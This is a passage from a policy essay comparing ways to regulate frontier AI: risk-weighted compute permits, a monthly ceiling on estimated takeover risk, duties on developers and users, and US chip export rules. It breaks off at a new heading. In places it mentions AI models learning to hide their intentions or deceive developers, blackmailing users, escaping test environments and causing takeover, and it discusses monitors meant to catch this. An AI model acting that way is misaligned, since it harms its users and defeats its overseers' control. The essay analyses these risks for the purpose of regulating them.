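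Later research on the same programme suggests that an unweighted market does not always make the pattern of damage worse. Deschenes and Weber (2025), in *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, used monthly records from 3,722 generating units, some inside the programme and some outside, to estimate what each regulated unit would have emitted without it. The market reduced emissions from regulated units by about 28%, at a cost of $413 million. Making every coal unit cut by an equal share would have cost about six times as much for the same total reduction. The market still produced similar improvements in air quality, because the units that cut most were not especially harmful or harmless.

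Deschenes and Weber compared the market with equal cuts, not with a weighted market, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, their result implies that weights matter most when the developers that want the most compute also have the riskiest models, because the differences in harm per unit then add up and a plain market does worse. The differences roughly cancel out when harm per unit has little to do with who buys permits.

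### An accurate unit or an active market

Salzman and Ruhl compare the way simple wetland units replaced detailed ones to Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. Regulators had developed about 40 methods for assessing wetlands, and more than half of them assessed not only whether a site made suitable habitat but also how it functioned. Many of these worked only for certain kinds of wetland or certain species, and the advanced ones required a lot of data.

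Allowing trades only between similar sites, a common remedy for a crude unit, makes trading harder. Salzman and Ruhl point out that a market needs differences between the traders and their goods, since people have no reason to swap identical things. As the regulator divides the market more finely, each trade becomes fairer but traders have fewer possible partners. Muller and Mendelsohn, writing for the Cato Institute, add that very thin markets may be vulnerable to manipulation. They prefer trading ratios because everyone can stay in a single market.

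Risk weights have the same advantage. Christoph's permits would all be identical, and the weight would matter only when a developer used them. Two firms could trade without investigating each other's models, so evaluation would add less to the cost of each trade than it does for wetlands. A buyer would still need to know its own weight to decide how many permits to buy, and a firm unsure of its weight would probably keep some in reserve. Few companies train the largest models, so the market would have few traders from the start, and one firm that held on to its permits could raise the price for the rest.

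Ratios can also go wrong when land prices don't match them. Salzman and Ruhl imagine a programme that treats one acre of valuable habitat as equal to five acres of ordinary habitat. A developer who destroys five ordinary acres must protect either five other ordinary acres or one valuable acre. If five ordinary acres cost $15,000 and one valuable acre costs $10,000, every developer will choose the valuable acre. The ordinary habitat gradually disappears, although the programme was supposed to preserve a balance of both.

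AI risk weights could fail in the same way, because they would in effect set how much firms gain from each safeguard. If a new filter and a much stronger defence against theft each lowered a firm's weight by 0.2, and the filter cost a tenth as much, firms would buy the filter first and might never add the defence. The regulator would need to know how much each measure reduces risk, and keep the reductions in weight in line with that as prices and technology changed.

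### What an AI weight would contain

The weight for a model would be its expected harm per unit of compute, divided by that of a reference model with a weight of 1. For deliberate misuse, the expected harm is roughly the number of people who try, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail to stop them and by the extra harm the model lets them do. Because these quantities multiply, a scorecard that added up points would give the wrong answer. For example, an excellent filter against requests for help with biological weapons prevents very little harm on a model that could not provide such help anyway.

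An adequate weight would also have to cover the tools the model can operate, the chance that somebody steals it and the chance that it acts against its developer's wishes. The regulator would then have to combine risks as different as bank fraud and a pandemic in one number. Muller and Mendelsohn had to make such choices even for air pollution. As they explain in their Cato Institute article, they valued each expected year of life equally, which gave less weight to deaths among the elderly. They could at least draw on studies of how polluted air affects death rates. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so an honest estimate of the weight could span a very wide range.

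Christoph says independent evaluations would "inform" the multiplier, but he does not say who would make the final decision. If developers chose and paid their own evaluators, lenient evaluators would attract more business. If officials decided, they would regain much of the discretion that the AI Futures Project hoped to remove by counting unweighted compute.

Christoph cites banking as a precedent. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and they need more of it for riskier assets. This is one of the largest systems of risk weights in use, and it has lasted for decades. It also failed badly before the financial crisis of 2008, when banks bought large amounts of highly rated mortgage securities. These had low weights, but many turned out to be far more dangerous than their ratings implied. The weights had encouraged banks to look for assets whose official risk was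 lower than their real risk. AI developers would have the same incentive, and would usually know more about their models than the evaluators did.

Coarse bands might be the most practical answer. A regulator could use weights of 1, 2 and 4, much as the planners in Long Island Sound used zones, and evaluators would only have to place each developer in a band. This would be quicker than calculating an exact figure, and harder to dispute. But firms in the middle of a band would have little reason to lower their risk, while those just above a boundary would have a very strong reason to contest their placement.

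### Changes after training

Developers need permits before they train a model, but evaluators cannot test it until it exists. The regulator could set a provisional weight based on the developer's previous model and its plans for the new one, then correct it after testing. A firm whose weight turned out to be 2 instead of 1 would need twice as many permits, perhaps when nobody was selling. It would also have already paid for training, and would press hard for a lower weight.

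A model's risk can also change after release. A chimney in New Jersey stays where it is, so its risk weight changes only slowly, as the population and the science change. But within days, a developer can connect a model to new tools, relax its filters or open it to a different group of customers. It can also publish the model's weights, after which users can remove many of the safeguards that justified the original discount. None of this changes the compute used in training, and a permit that the developer has already given up cannot be adjusted to reflect it.

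Wetland law is a discouraging precedent. Salzman and Ruhl report that many developers who had to create replacement habitat planted what the permit required and then moved on. Officials found it hard to monitor whether the new wetlands succeeded. An AI developer could similarly have excellent safeguards on the day of the evaluation and let them weaken afterwards, particularly if they annoyed paying customers.

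A regulator could instead require the developer to hold w × C permits in each period that the model remained available, with a new value of w after each important change. Some pollution programmes already put issue and expiry dates on permits, and a risk weight could expire in the same way. This would deal with most changes to a service that the developer controls. It would not work well for published model weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them if it stops paying, so the regulator would have to collect the full charge before publication. The scheme would also depend less on training compute and more on decisions about deployment.

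*Risk Tokens*, an essay by the investor mhdempsey, proposes pricing the use of AI models instead of their training. Especially risky outputs would be classified and charged at a price that adjusts to limit dangerous uses. The price would therefore depend on what people do with a model, which a weight set at training cannot. But price is a weak barrier when a few answers could be enough for an attack, since a well-funded attacker would pay and a poorly funded university laboratory might not. A system that can recognise a dangerous request can also refuse it, or ask who is making it. Anyone running a downloaded model on their own computers would also avoid the charge.

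### Whether a rough price beats none

Christoph responds to such difficulties by arguing that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all." He points to the European carbon market, which began in 2005 with too many permits. Prices crashed and critics declared it a failure, but regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. Other policies contributed to that fall, but the history shows that a government can start with a flawed market and repair it.

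Regulators could correct the European market's main early fault, the number of permits, without changing what a permit measured, but correcting faulty weights would change that. If a unit of one developer's compute does three times as much expected harm as a unit of another's, a plain count understates their relative risk by a factor of three. Weights of 1 and 2 would reduce the error to a factor of 1.5, so they would be well worth using even though they are wrong. Weights of 1 and 12 would overstate the relative risk by a factor of four, which is worse than the plain count.

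Rough weights therefore help only if their errors are smaller than the differences in risk they are meant to correct. That may well be true when comparing a model with almost no safeguards to one with strong safeguards and tight security, because evaluators are very unlikely to rank them in the wrong order. It is much less likely when comparing similar models from two leading developers, and such developers would do most of the trading.

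## The case for budgeting estimated risk directly

A regulator that must estimate each model's risk to weight its compute could limit the risk directly instead. The AI Futures Project would ideally do this, since it regards limits on compute or capability as imperfect proxies for the risk of losing control to AI. This rule would be a risk budget, a cap on the estimated probability or expected amount of harm that a firm, sector or country may cause over a set period.

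### One per cent a month

Under the proposal, the government would appoint several outside assessors and require leading AI companies to give them the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The regulator would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and each company's average would have to stay below a ceiling, for example 1% a month. The assessors have to look ahead because nobody could correct a takeover afterwards. They also have to assess the company as a whole, since it might train much more capable models during the period.

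The 1% comes from an example the group offers only as an illustration. In it, assessors expect AI to take 18 months at full speed to get from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of a takeover along the way at 75%. They think regulation could keep the United States ahead of China while reducing that chance to about 40%, which three companies would share.

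If n companies each run a risk r every month, and all these risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover within m months is

1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

Three companies that each run a 1% risk a month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months, so the group's arithmetic is right. A 75% combined risk over 18 months at full speed would mean about 2.5% a month for each company, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by roughly 60%.

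But slowing AI down adds months that the example doesn't seem to include. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If three companies used that year and took 30 months instead of 18, each at 1% risk a month, the total risk would be about 60%. To keep it at 40%, each would have to average less than 0.6% a month. If new companies brought the number to six, each at 1% a month, the total would pass 40% in nine months. A ceiling on each company's monthly risk therefore doesn't cap the overall risk unless the regulator also limits the number of companies and months, or lowers the ceiling as they increase. The group would instead allow more than 1% in the most dangerous months, late in the process, because the early months would probably use less.

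### Credit for safer designs

Under a risk ceiling, unlike a compute limit, a company could gain permission to continue by lowering its estimated risk. It could choose a design that costs more to run but lets people follow the model's reasoning. It could also avoid penalising a model for what it writes while working through a problem, since such penalties might teach the model to hide its intentions. It could pay for AI monitors to watch its internal systems, or give a named person the power to withdraw a model that misbehaves. Companies might agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because each company's estimated risk would fall. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster and use its more capable models for safety research.

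*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), compares such a ceiling with fixed shares of compute. With fixed shares, the productivity of safety research affects how risky new capabilities are but not when they arrive, whereas under a ceiling, which limits the risk, it affects how long they are delayed. In Gan's scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model without any protection would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a company devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If the company has 30 months before a rival might overtake it, the research must be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes to meet the ceiling in time. Nobody has measured that productivity,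 so a government can't be sure of meeting both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan also separates the danger of running a model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance and not its speed. A monthly ceiling is poorly suited to the second danger. Suppose moving to the next generation adds 12 percentage points of risk and the ceiling is 1 point a month. A company that advances in six months incurs 2 points a month and breaks the rule, while one that takes a year just meets it. Both incur the same danger from the advance, but the slower company also runs its existing models for longer. The delay reduces risk only if the company uses it to make the next generation safer.

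The AI Futures Project acknowledges related weaknesses in a ceiling on near-term risk. Such a ceiling may not do enough to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results, and it may miss the harm caused when a rival steals a model or copies its abilities.

### Other limits and budgets

Other industries have used numerical risk limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The International Center for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* recommends drawing on such industries to set definite limits for AI.

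The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants a limit of this sort for human extinction. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he puts the acceptable chance between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A podcast summary by Shortform (2025) reports his limit as less than one in 100 million a year. A company at 1% a month would have a yearly risk of about 11%, more than ten million times as high. But Russell's figure is the risk he thinks people should accept, while the AI Futures Project's is what it thinks the United States could achieve without losing its lead. The group calls its own figure "enormously high" but thinks companies might struggle to meet even that.

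*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a risk budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. Ideally, regulators would set the total through a democratic process. One of the paper's example limits is a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer that wanted to concentrate on coding could allocate more of its budget to cyberattacks. The developer would then translate each share into something measurable. In a fictional example, a model that scored 60% on a cybersecurity test would need a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that couldn't reach that level would have to pause development.

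Applying a risk budget would still require proxies, because staff and auditors would check a test score and a security standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that AI companies mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds. The budget still matters because it gives a reason for setting those thresholds at one level rather than another.

*CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget within a single AI system. It gives separate allowances to the data, the hardware and the models:

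B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

The system's estimated risk must stay at or below B, and its operators keep updating the estimate as they learn more.

None of these schemes lets one firm transfer its allowance to another, but *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of an online guide to managing what it calls delegation risk, proposes this. A public decision would set a cap on total AI risk and divide it among sectors, organisations and individual systems. Organisations with strong safety practices could then sell "trust permits" to those that wanted more capable AI. For a company starting on its own, the guide suggests a monthly risk cap in dollars, trading between teams and a 10% reduction each year. It concedes that AI risk depends on subjective assessment, whereas sensors can measure carbon dioxide. It also leaves open whether a given risk belongs to the developer, the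 company deploying the model or the user.

### When assessors disagree

Estimates of AI risk differ widely even among people who know the industry well. In the article that quotes Russell, the heads of Anthropic and Google put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 25% and 10%, and Elon Musk put it at 20%. An assessor with internal access would instead estimate one company's risk over one month, and would have better evidence. But that evidence may not settle disagreements about how a future model would behave.

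A larger study gives some idea of the possible error. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them. Their combined judgements were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is reasonable agreement for deciding which risks deserve attention, but with a ceiling of 1%, an error of that size could turn a true risk of 1% into an estimate of 0.1% or 10%.

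Assessors might also disagree about what to count. Many AI organisations judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers use different baselines. If one assessor counted the whole chance of a takeover and another subtracted the part that rivals would have caused anyway, their estimates could differ widely even if they agreed on every fact. The government would have to set a single baseline before averaging the estimates.

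Averaging can let one assessor decide the result. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The average is about 2.1%, so the company fails. If someone who says 1.5% replaces the assessor who said 5%, the average falls to 0.9% and the company passes without having changed anything. Any one of the three can fail a company by giving an estimate above 3%, whatever the other two say. Using the middle estimate would prevent this, but it would also ignore a lone assessor who had noticed something the others missed.

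A year without a takeover would give a regulator almost no evidence about which risk estimate was better. A company with a monthly risk of 1% has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 99% for a company at 0.1%. Regulators also couldn't learn from repeated failures, as air crash investigators do, because an irreversible takeover could happen only once.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). On average, the experts agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They still wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), and wanted companies to examine a system further if it exceeded one (1.49). Their average rating was exactly zero for a strict rule forbidding the release of such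 a system. This doesn't rule out a binding ceiling, but it suggests that many experts would more readily trust risk estimates to trigger an investigation than to block a release.

### Pressure on the assessors

A company could gain a great deal by persuading assessors to lower an estimate from 1.2% to 0.9%. The AI Futures Project expects companies to try, and doubts that it would be easy to build an institution that could resist them. Schuett and colleagues found strong agreement that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). The companies' own risk management is also a weak foundation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their published safety policies against practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best result on every criterion would have scored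 only 54%.

The AI Futures Project notes that an existing assessment of AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no numerical estimates of risk. Readers commenting on the project's proposal objected that METR's access is voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then withdraw access when an assessment threatened to interrupt training. One reader contrasted this with banking, where the law gives examiners access that banks can't really refuse. A binding ceiling would need a similar law, so that companies couldn't shut out assessors whose findings were unfavourable.

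Legal powers would protect assessors from companies but not from the government. Officials who chose the assessors could punish a disliked company by appointing someone known for high estimates, or help a favoured one by removing that person. Using the same weights for every company would limit this, but assessors could still judge companies differently, and bias would be hard to prove. The group also suggests relaxing the ceiling if China speeds up, which would give officials a respectable reason to raise it whenever companies complained. Fixed terms for assessors and published reasons for each estimate would help, although companies would want to keep some of the evidence secret.

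### Precise enough for a ceiling

Salzman and Ruhl's objection that risk is a poor measure of some losses is weaker for a budget that covers only AI takeover, since every company's estimate refers to the same outcome. The objection is stronger if the budget also covers fraud and cyberattacks, and the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted different thresholds for different harms. Speed may also be less of a problem, because assessors already working inside a company might update their estimates fairly quickly, though probably not for every proposed trade.

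Estimates given as ranges remain a serious obstacle to trading. Suppose assessors believe a company has cut its monthly risk from 0.8% to 0.3%, and it sells the 0.5-percentage-point difference. If its risk has really fallen only to 0.7%, and the buyer's rises by the full 0.5 points, their combined risk goes up by 0.4 points even though the accounts balance. Without trading, the mistake would not allow another company to take more risk.

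Supporters of a ceiling for each company can reply that the regulator only needs to know whether a company's risk is above or below the ceiling. Suppose estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A company with a true monthly risk of 0.05% will get an estimate of at most 0.5% and pass a 1% ceiling, while a company at 20% will get an estimate of at least 2% and fail. The regulator could misjudge only companies whose true risk lies between 0.1% and 10%. This wide range includes the 2.5% a month in the AI Futures Project's full-speed example. A regulator who wanted to be sure that no company exceeded 1% would have to set the ceiling for estimates at 0.1%, which would stop some companies whose true risk was below 1%.

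With estimates this rough, two risk limits would work better than one. British nuclear regulation sets its unacceptable level of risk at 100 times its broadly acceptable level. Schuett and colleagues' experts favoured a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies between the two limits would keep adding precautions unless the costs were grossly disproportionate to the benefits (0.90). With limits of 0.01% and 1% a month, a tenfold error could not move a company from below the lower limit to above the upper one, or the reverse. At worst, a company that was too dangerous would be placed between the limits, where it could keep operating but would still have to reduce its risk.

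## The case for attaching duties to firms, users and uses

Counting compute, weighting it and budgeting risk all require a regulator to express danger in units. Supporters of another group of proposals, which need no units, argue that if harm depends on who holds a model and what they do with it, the law should put duties on whoever controls those things. In the sum for total damage, permits and charges affect eᵢ, the amount of compute, while a duty to vet customers or guard a model against theft affects dᵢ, the harm each unit does.

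Acting on dᵢ works best when a few people cause most of the harm. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers who use its model equally, and one of them accounts for 90% of the expected harm. A charge that makes everyone use the model 10% less would reduce both expected harm and useful work by about 10%. A check that catches the dangerous customer half the time would reduce expected harm by 45% and require little more than some form-filling from the other 999. The advantage disappears if nobody can identify dangerous customers in advance, or if every customer poses about the same small risk.

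### The developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who cited o1-mini in criticising compute thresholds, would place the main duties on the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

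Research spending is no better a measure of danger than compute, but this trigger uses spending only to decide which companies the law covers. A company that spends $10 billion has the same basic duties as one that spends $2 billion, so the trigger works as long as the companies with the most dangerous projects also spend heavily on research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that cover companies because some serious failures do not come from any particular model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, letting a foreign government steal it and train powerful models of its own. It might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. They also imagine a developer with two models that could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. One is a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other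 is much weaker but has that knowledge.

They compare AI companies with banks and drug makers. Once a drug leaves the factory, its maker can do little to make it riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, and American law regulates banks largely as institutions. AI services are more like banking, since attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards after its release.

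If a law covers the company, lawmakers also don't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and connect the models they already have. Requiring a report on every tweak would be unworkable, but requiring one only after a complete retraining would miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities or tendencies it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions as it makes them. They are wary of a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous behaviour, because developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

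The proposal leaves open how heavy the duties should be. They could range from publishing safety information, to appointing a compulsory chief risk officer, to undergoing constant inspection as nuclear plants do. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, discusses a self-regulatory body that every leading developer would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. The Cato Institute points to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that uses an industry's expertise and keeps up with its pace.

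A company might try to escape a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could deal with this, since banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one, and the trigger would cover so few companies that an attempt to evade it would be obvious. They worry more about smaller developers. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a $1 billion trigger would miss most of the danger, and they admit they "do not have any very good answer" to that. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they fear that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. The trigger is therefore best suited to dangers that only the richest developers can create.

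### Loans, job adverts and other uses

A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications knows much more about those loans than the model's developer does. The bank might also use the model to write the menu for its Christmas party, which needs no regulation. A law on uses can put a duty on the bank for the loans and ignore the menu. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's summary, American advocates of this approach say it protects innovation "by giving model developers the freedom to experiment", without licences or a mass of technical standards. Governments can also rely partly on existing law, because identity fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses.

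The EU's AI Act takes this approach in its rules on high-risk uses, which apply regardless of how much compute went into a system. Annex III lists these uses, which include sorting job applicants, judging whether someone is creditworthy, marking students' work and helping to run critical infrastructure. A company that supplies a system for one of these purposes must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system must follow the instructions and assign competent staff to supervise it.

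A Texas bill, HB 1709, shows how far such a law can reach. Legislators considered it until March 2025, and bills with the same basic framework have been introduced in at least a dozen states. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, credit, insurance and other services. It counted the small choices leading up to a decision as decisions themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advert. Using a chatbot to help write the job description might have required one too.

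They argue that such duties would discourage businesses from adopting AI and push decisions about it up to senior management, although much of the benefit of a new technology comes from people throughout the economy trying it out. This is a good objection to the Texas bill but a weaker one to use-based law in general, because a law could cover only the final decision on a loan or a job. The EU's Act already exempts many systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment.

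### Danger before the first customer

Some of the most serious risks arise before anyone outside the company uses a model. A model might learn during training to deceive its developer. A customer who later used it would have little chance of detecting the problem and could become the victim. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law regulating how people use models makes little sense as protection against a model that might blackmail its own user. A thief could also steal an unreleased model from the developer's computers.

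According to the Cato Institute, some models have recently escaped their test environments at this stage, while companies were using them internally. A law on uses could treat the developer as a user of its own model, which would work for some activities, such as trading on financial markets. But legislators would have to list the relevant uses in advance, and they can hardly foresee everything a company might do with a model that nobody else has seen. Use-based rules therefore suit lending and hiring much better than they suit the loss of control that the AI Futures Project wants to prevent.

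### What the EU adds to compute

The EU's AI Act deals with some of these earlier risks through its separate rules for general-purpose models. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. They include training compute, the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. They also include the types of input and output the model handles, its test results, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use.

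The annex also covers how many people a model reaches. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users.

These facts are much more closely related to what makes dᵢ vary than compute is. If two models were trained with the same compute, but one operates software by itself for 50,000 businesses while the other translates documents for 50, the Commission could designate only the first. The annex does not specify how much each fact should count, so officials have to use their judgement. That would be a serious problem if they had to calculate a risk weight, but they only have to decide whether the extra duties apply.

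User numbers help show how far a fault in a popular model could spread, but they are a poor guide to the harm a terrorist group could do, because the group may be a single registered user. People who download a model and run it on their own machines may never register with the developer, so a model with many copies in circulation can appear to have few users.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed figure. The Commission can also amend the Act's thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The center wants Congress to direct a federal AI standards body to develop a similarly flexible definition, based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. Comparing models with the most advanced ones keeps the law focused on the frontier, but a model can still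 cause harm after a competitor overtakes it.

### Quotas for countries and terms for trusted firms

Regulators can also put duties on whoever holds the chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, published its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2025) reasoned that sending advanced models or chips abroad always creates some risk of theft or diversion, but that the degree "varies between different destinations and end users". The rule would therefore treat identical chips differently depending on who held them.

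The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan and Germany, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Strict controls continued for China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

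Every other country received a quota for 2025 to 2027, which BIS set in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the quota was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a government could double it by giving the United States certain assurances. Small orders did not count towards the quota. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts the limit for these orders at 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and lists a limit of 320,000 for a company that met strict security requirements.

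Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a special trusted status that let them place up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power at home. An American company with a million identical chips could therefore put up to 250,000 outside the allied group, including up to 70,000 in Brazil, which is more than Brazil's entire default quota of about 50,000. BIS was evidently more worried about who controlled the chips in Brazil than about how many there were.

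The Diffusion Rule counted units and set national limits, much as a cap does, but it did not treat the units as interchangeable. Unlike a carbon permit, a chip could not pass to a new holder without a licence or an exception. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. It did not restrict published weights and put no new restrictions on using models through online services.

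### The same chip with a different user

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not do so and would write a replacement, but it did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For eighteen months companies had to deal with an unrepealed rule that the government had said it would not enforce. The law firm Pillsbury warned them that the government has five years to bring a case over a breach of export law.

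The announcement also created doubt about older rules. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had acquired advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The number of chips is unknown, though one person in the supply chain told Reuters it was hundreds of thousands. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that a 2023 licence requirement still covered these subsidiaries wherever they operated (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

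A company can also avoid controls on buying chips by renting them. BIS (2026) says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its hardware is going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule exempted orders more than twice as large.

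The new rule also applies when a chip stays where it is and its user changes. If a data centre starts providing more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a transfer that needs authorisation. The rule also makes an exception for a particular use. Suppliers need no licence under this provision if they report the arrangement and the computing power serves only systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

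The rule still restricts some destinations, requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. It exempts American-owned recipients if their suppliers file monthly reports. It does not replace the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists among the provisions BIS removed. The current rules therefore control who uses the chips much more closely than who receives a finished model.

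### Knowing the customer

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. The US government would set a compute threshold high enough to spare most customers and adjust it over time. Above the threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Renting gives a regulator more control than selling does, because a provider can limit or suspend a customer's compute at any time.

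The November rule creates a version of this duty through hardware suppliers. Suppliers must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. Holland & Knight add that the rule reaches customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A data centre in Ireland may therefore have to ask a Canadian customer about that customer's own clients.

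Nationality and ownership are proxies, just as compute is. They work reasonably well for limiting how much computing power a rival country can use, but they are much less informative about misuse. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese military laboratory would count equally towards the threshold, while a criminal who controls a Canadian company might not count at all. A company that provides the model itself can usually learn more, because it may see what customers ask for. It can also reserve its most dangerous models for vetted users, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models.

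### What these duties cost

Duties that depend on context give officials a lot of discretion. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS then began judging applications for some of those chips individually. This changed the same customer's prospects of buying the same chip. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says BIS will also decide case by case on licences for data centres under the November rule. Individual licensing decisions offer much less protection against favouritism than the AI Futures Project's compute limits would.

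It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the agency used to say that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. The agency had also supported a bill that would extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A self-regulatory body would move some discretion from officials to the industry, and critics fear that it would either serve its members' interests or overregulate them. The article in Lawfare argues that careful design can limit both dangers.

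Rules on how businesses use AI would create paperwork for many more organisations than a rule for leading developers would. Suppose that 50,000 businesses each spend $20,000 assessing how they use AI, while ten developers each spend $10 million on safety reports. The businesses would spend $1 billion in total and the developers $100 million. The extra spending might be worthwhile if the businesses know things the developers don't, but many would have to answer technical questions about models they didn't build and can't inspect.

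Dividing responsibility also leaves gaps. A financial regulator may examine a bank's loan decisions without checking whether the model is secure. A cloud company may verify who owns a customer without learning what the customer is training. Even a duty on the right company may be too weak. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It also says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.

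Finally, these duties do not limit total harm, and neither does a risk ceiling for each company. The November rule has a similar weakness because it applies its threshold to each data centre or linked group of data centres. A Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten large, unconnected data centres, equivalent to about 7,000 H100s in total, without reaching the threshold at any of them, if they had no other customers from the restricted countries. BIS could tell each supplier that it needed a licence, but it would first have to notice the pattern. A government that wanted a firm limit could bring back national quotas like those in the Diffusion Rule, but it would then have to choose a unit to count.

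## How much harm varies between models, safeguards, users and settings

A government choosing a unit would need to know how much dᵢ, the expected harm per unit, varies. Nobody can measure expected harm directly, since the worst outcomes have not happened. Developers and government testers measure things that come before harm, such as how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, how often a model breaks into a simulated network, or how far a beginner gets with laboratory work. These measurements are most informative about dᵢ when only one factor changes between tests.

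### One model under two names

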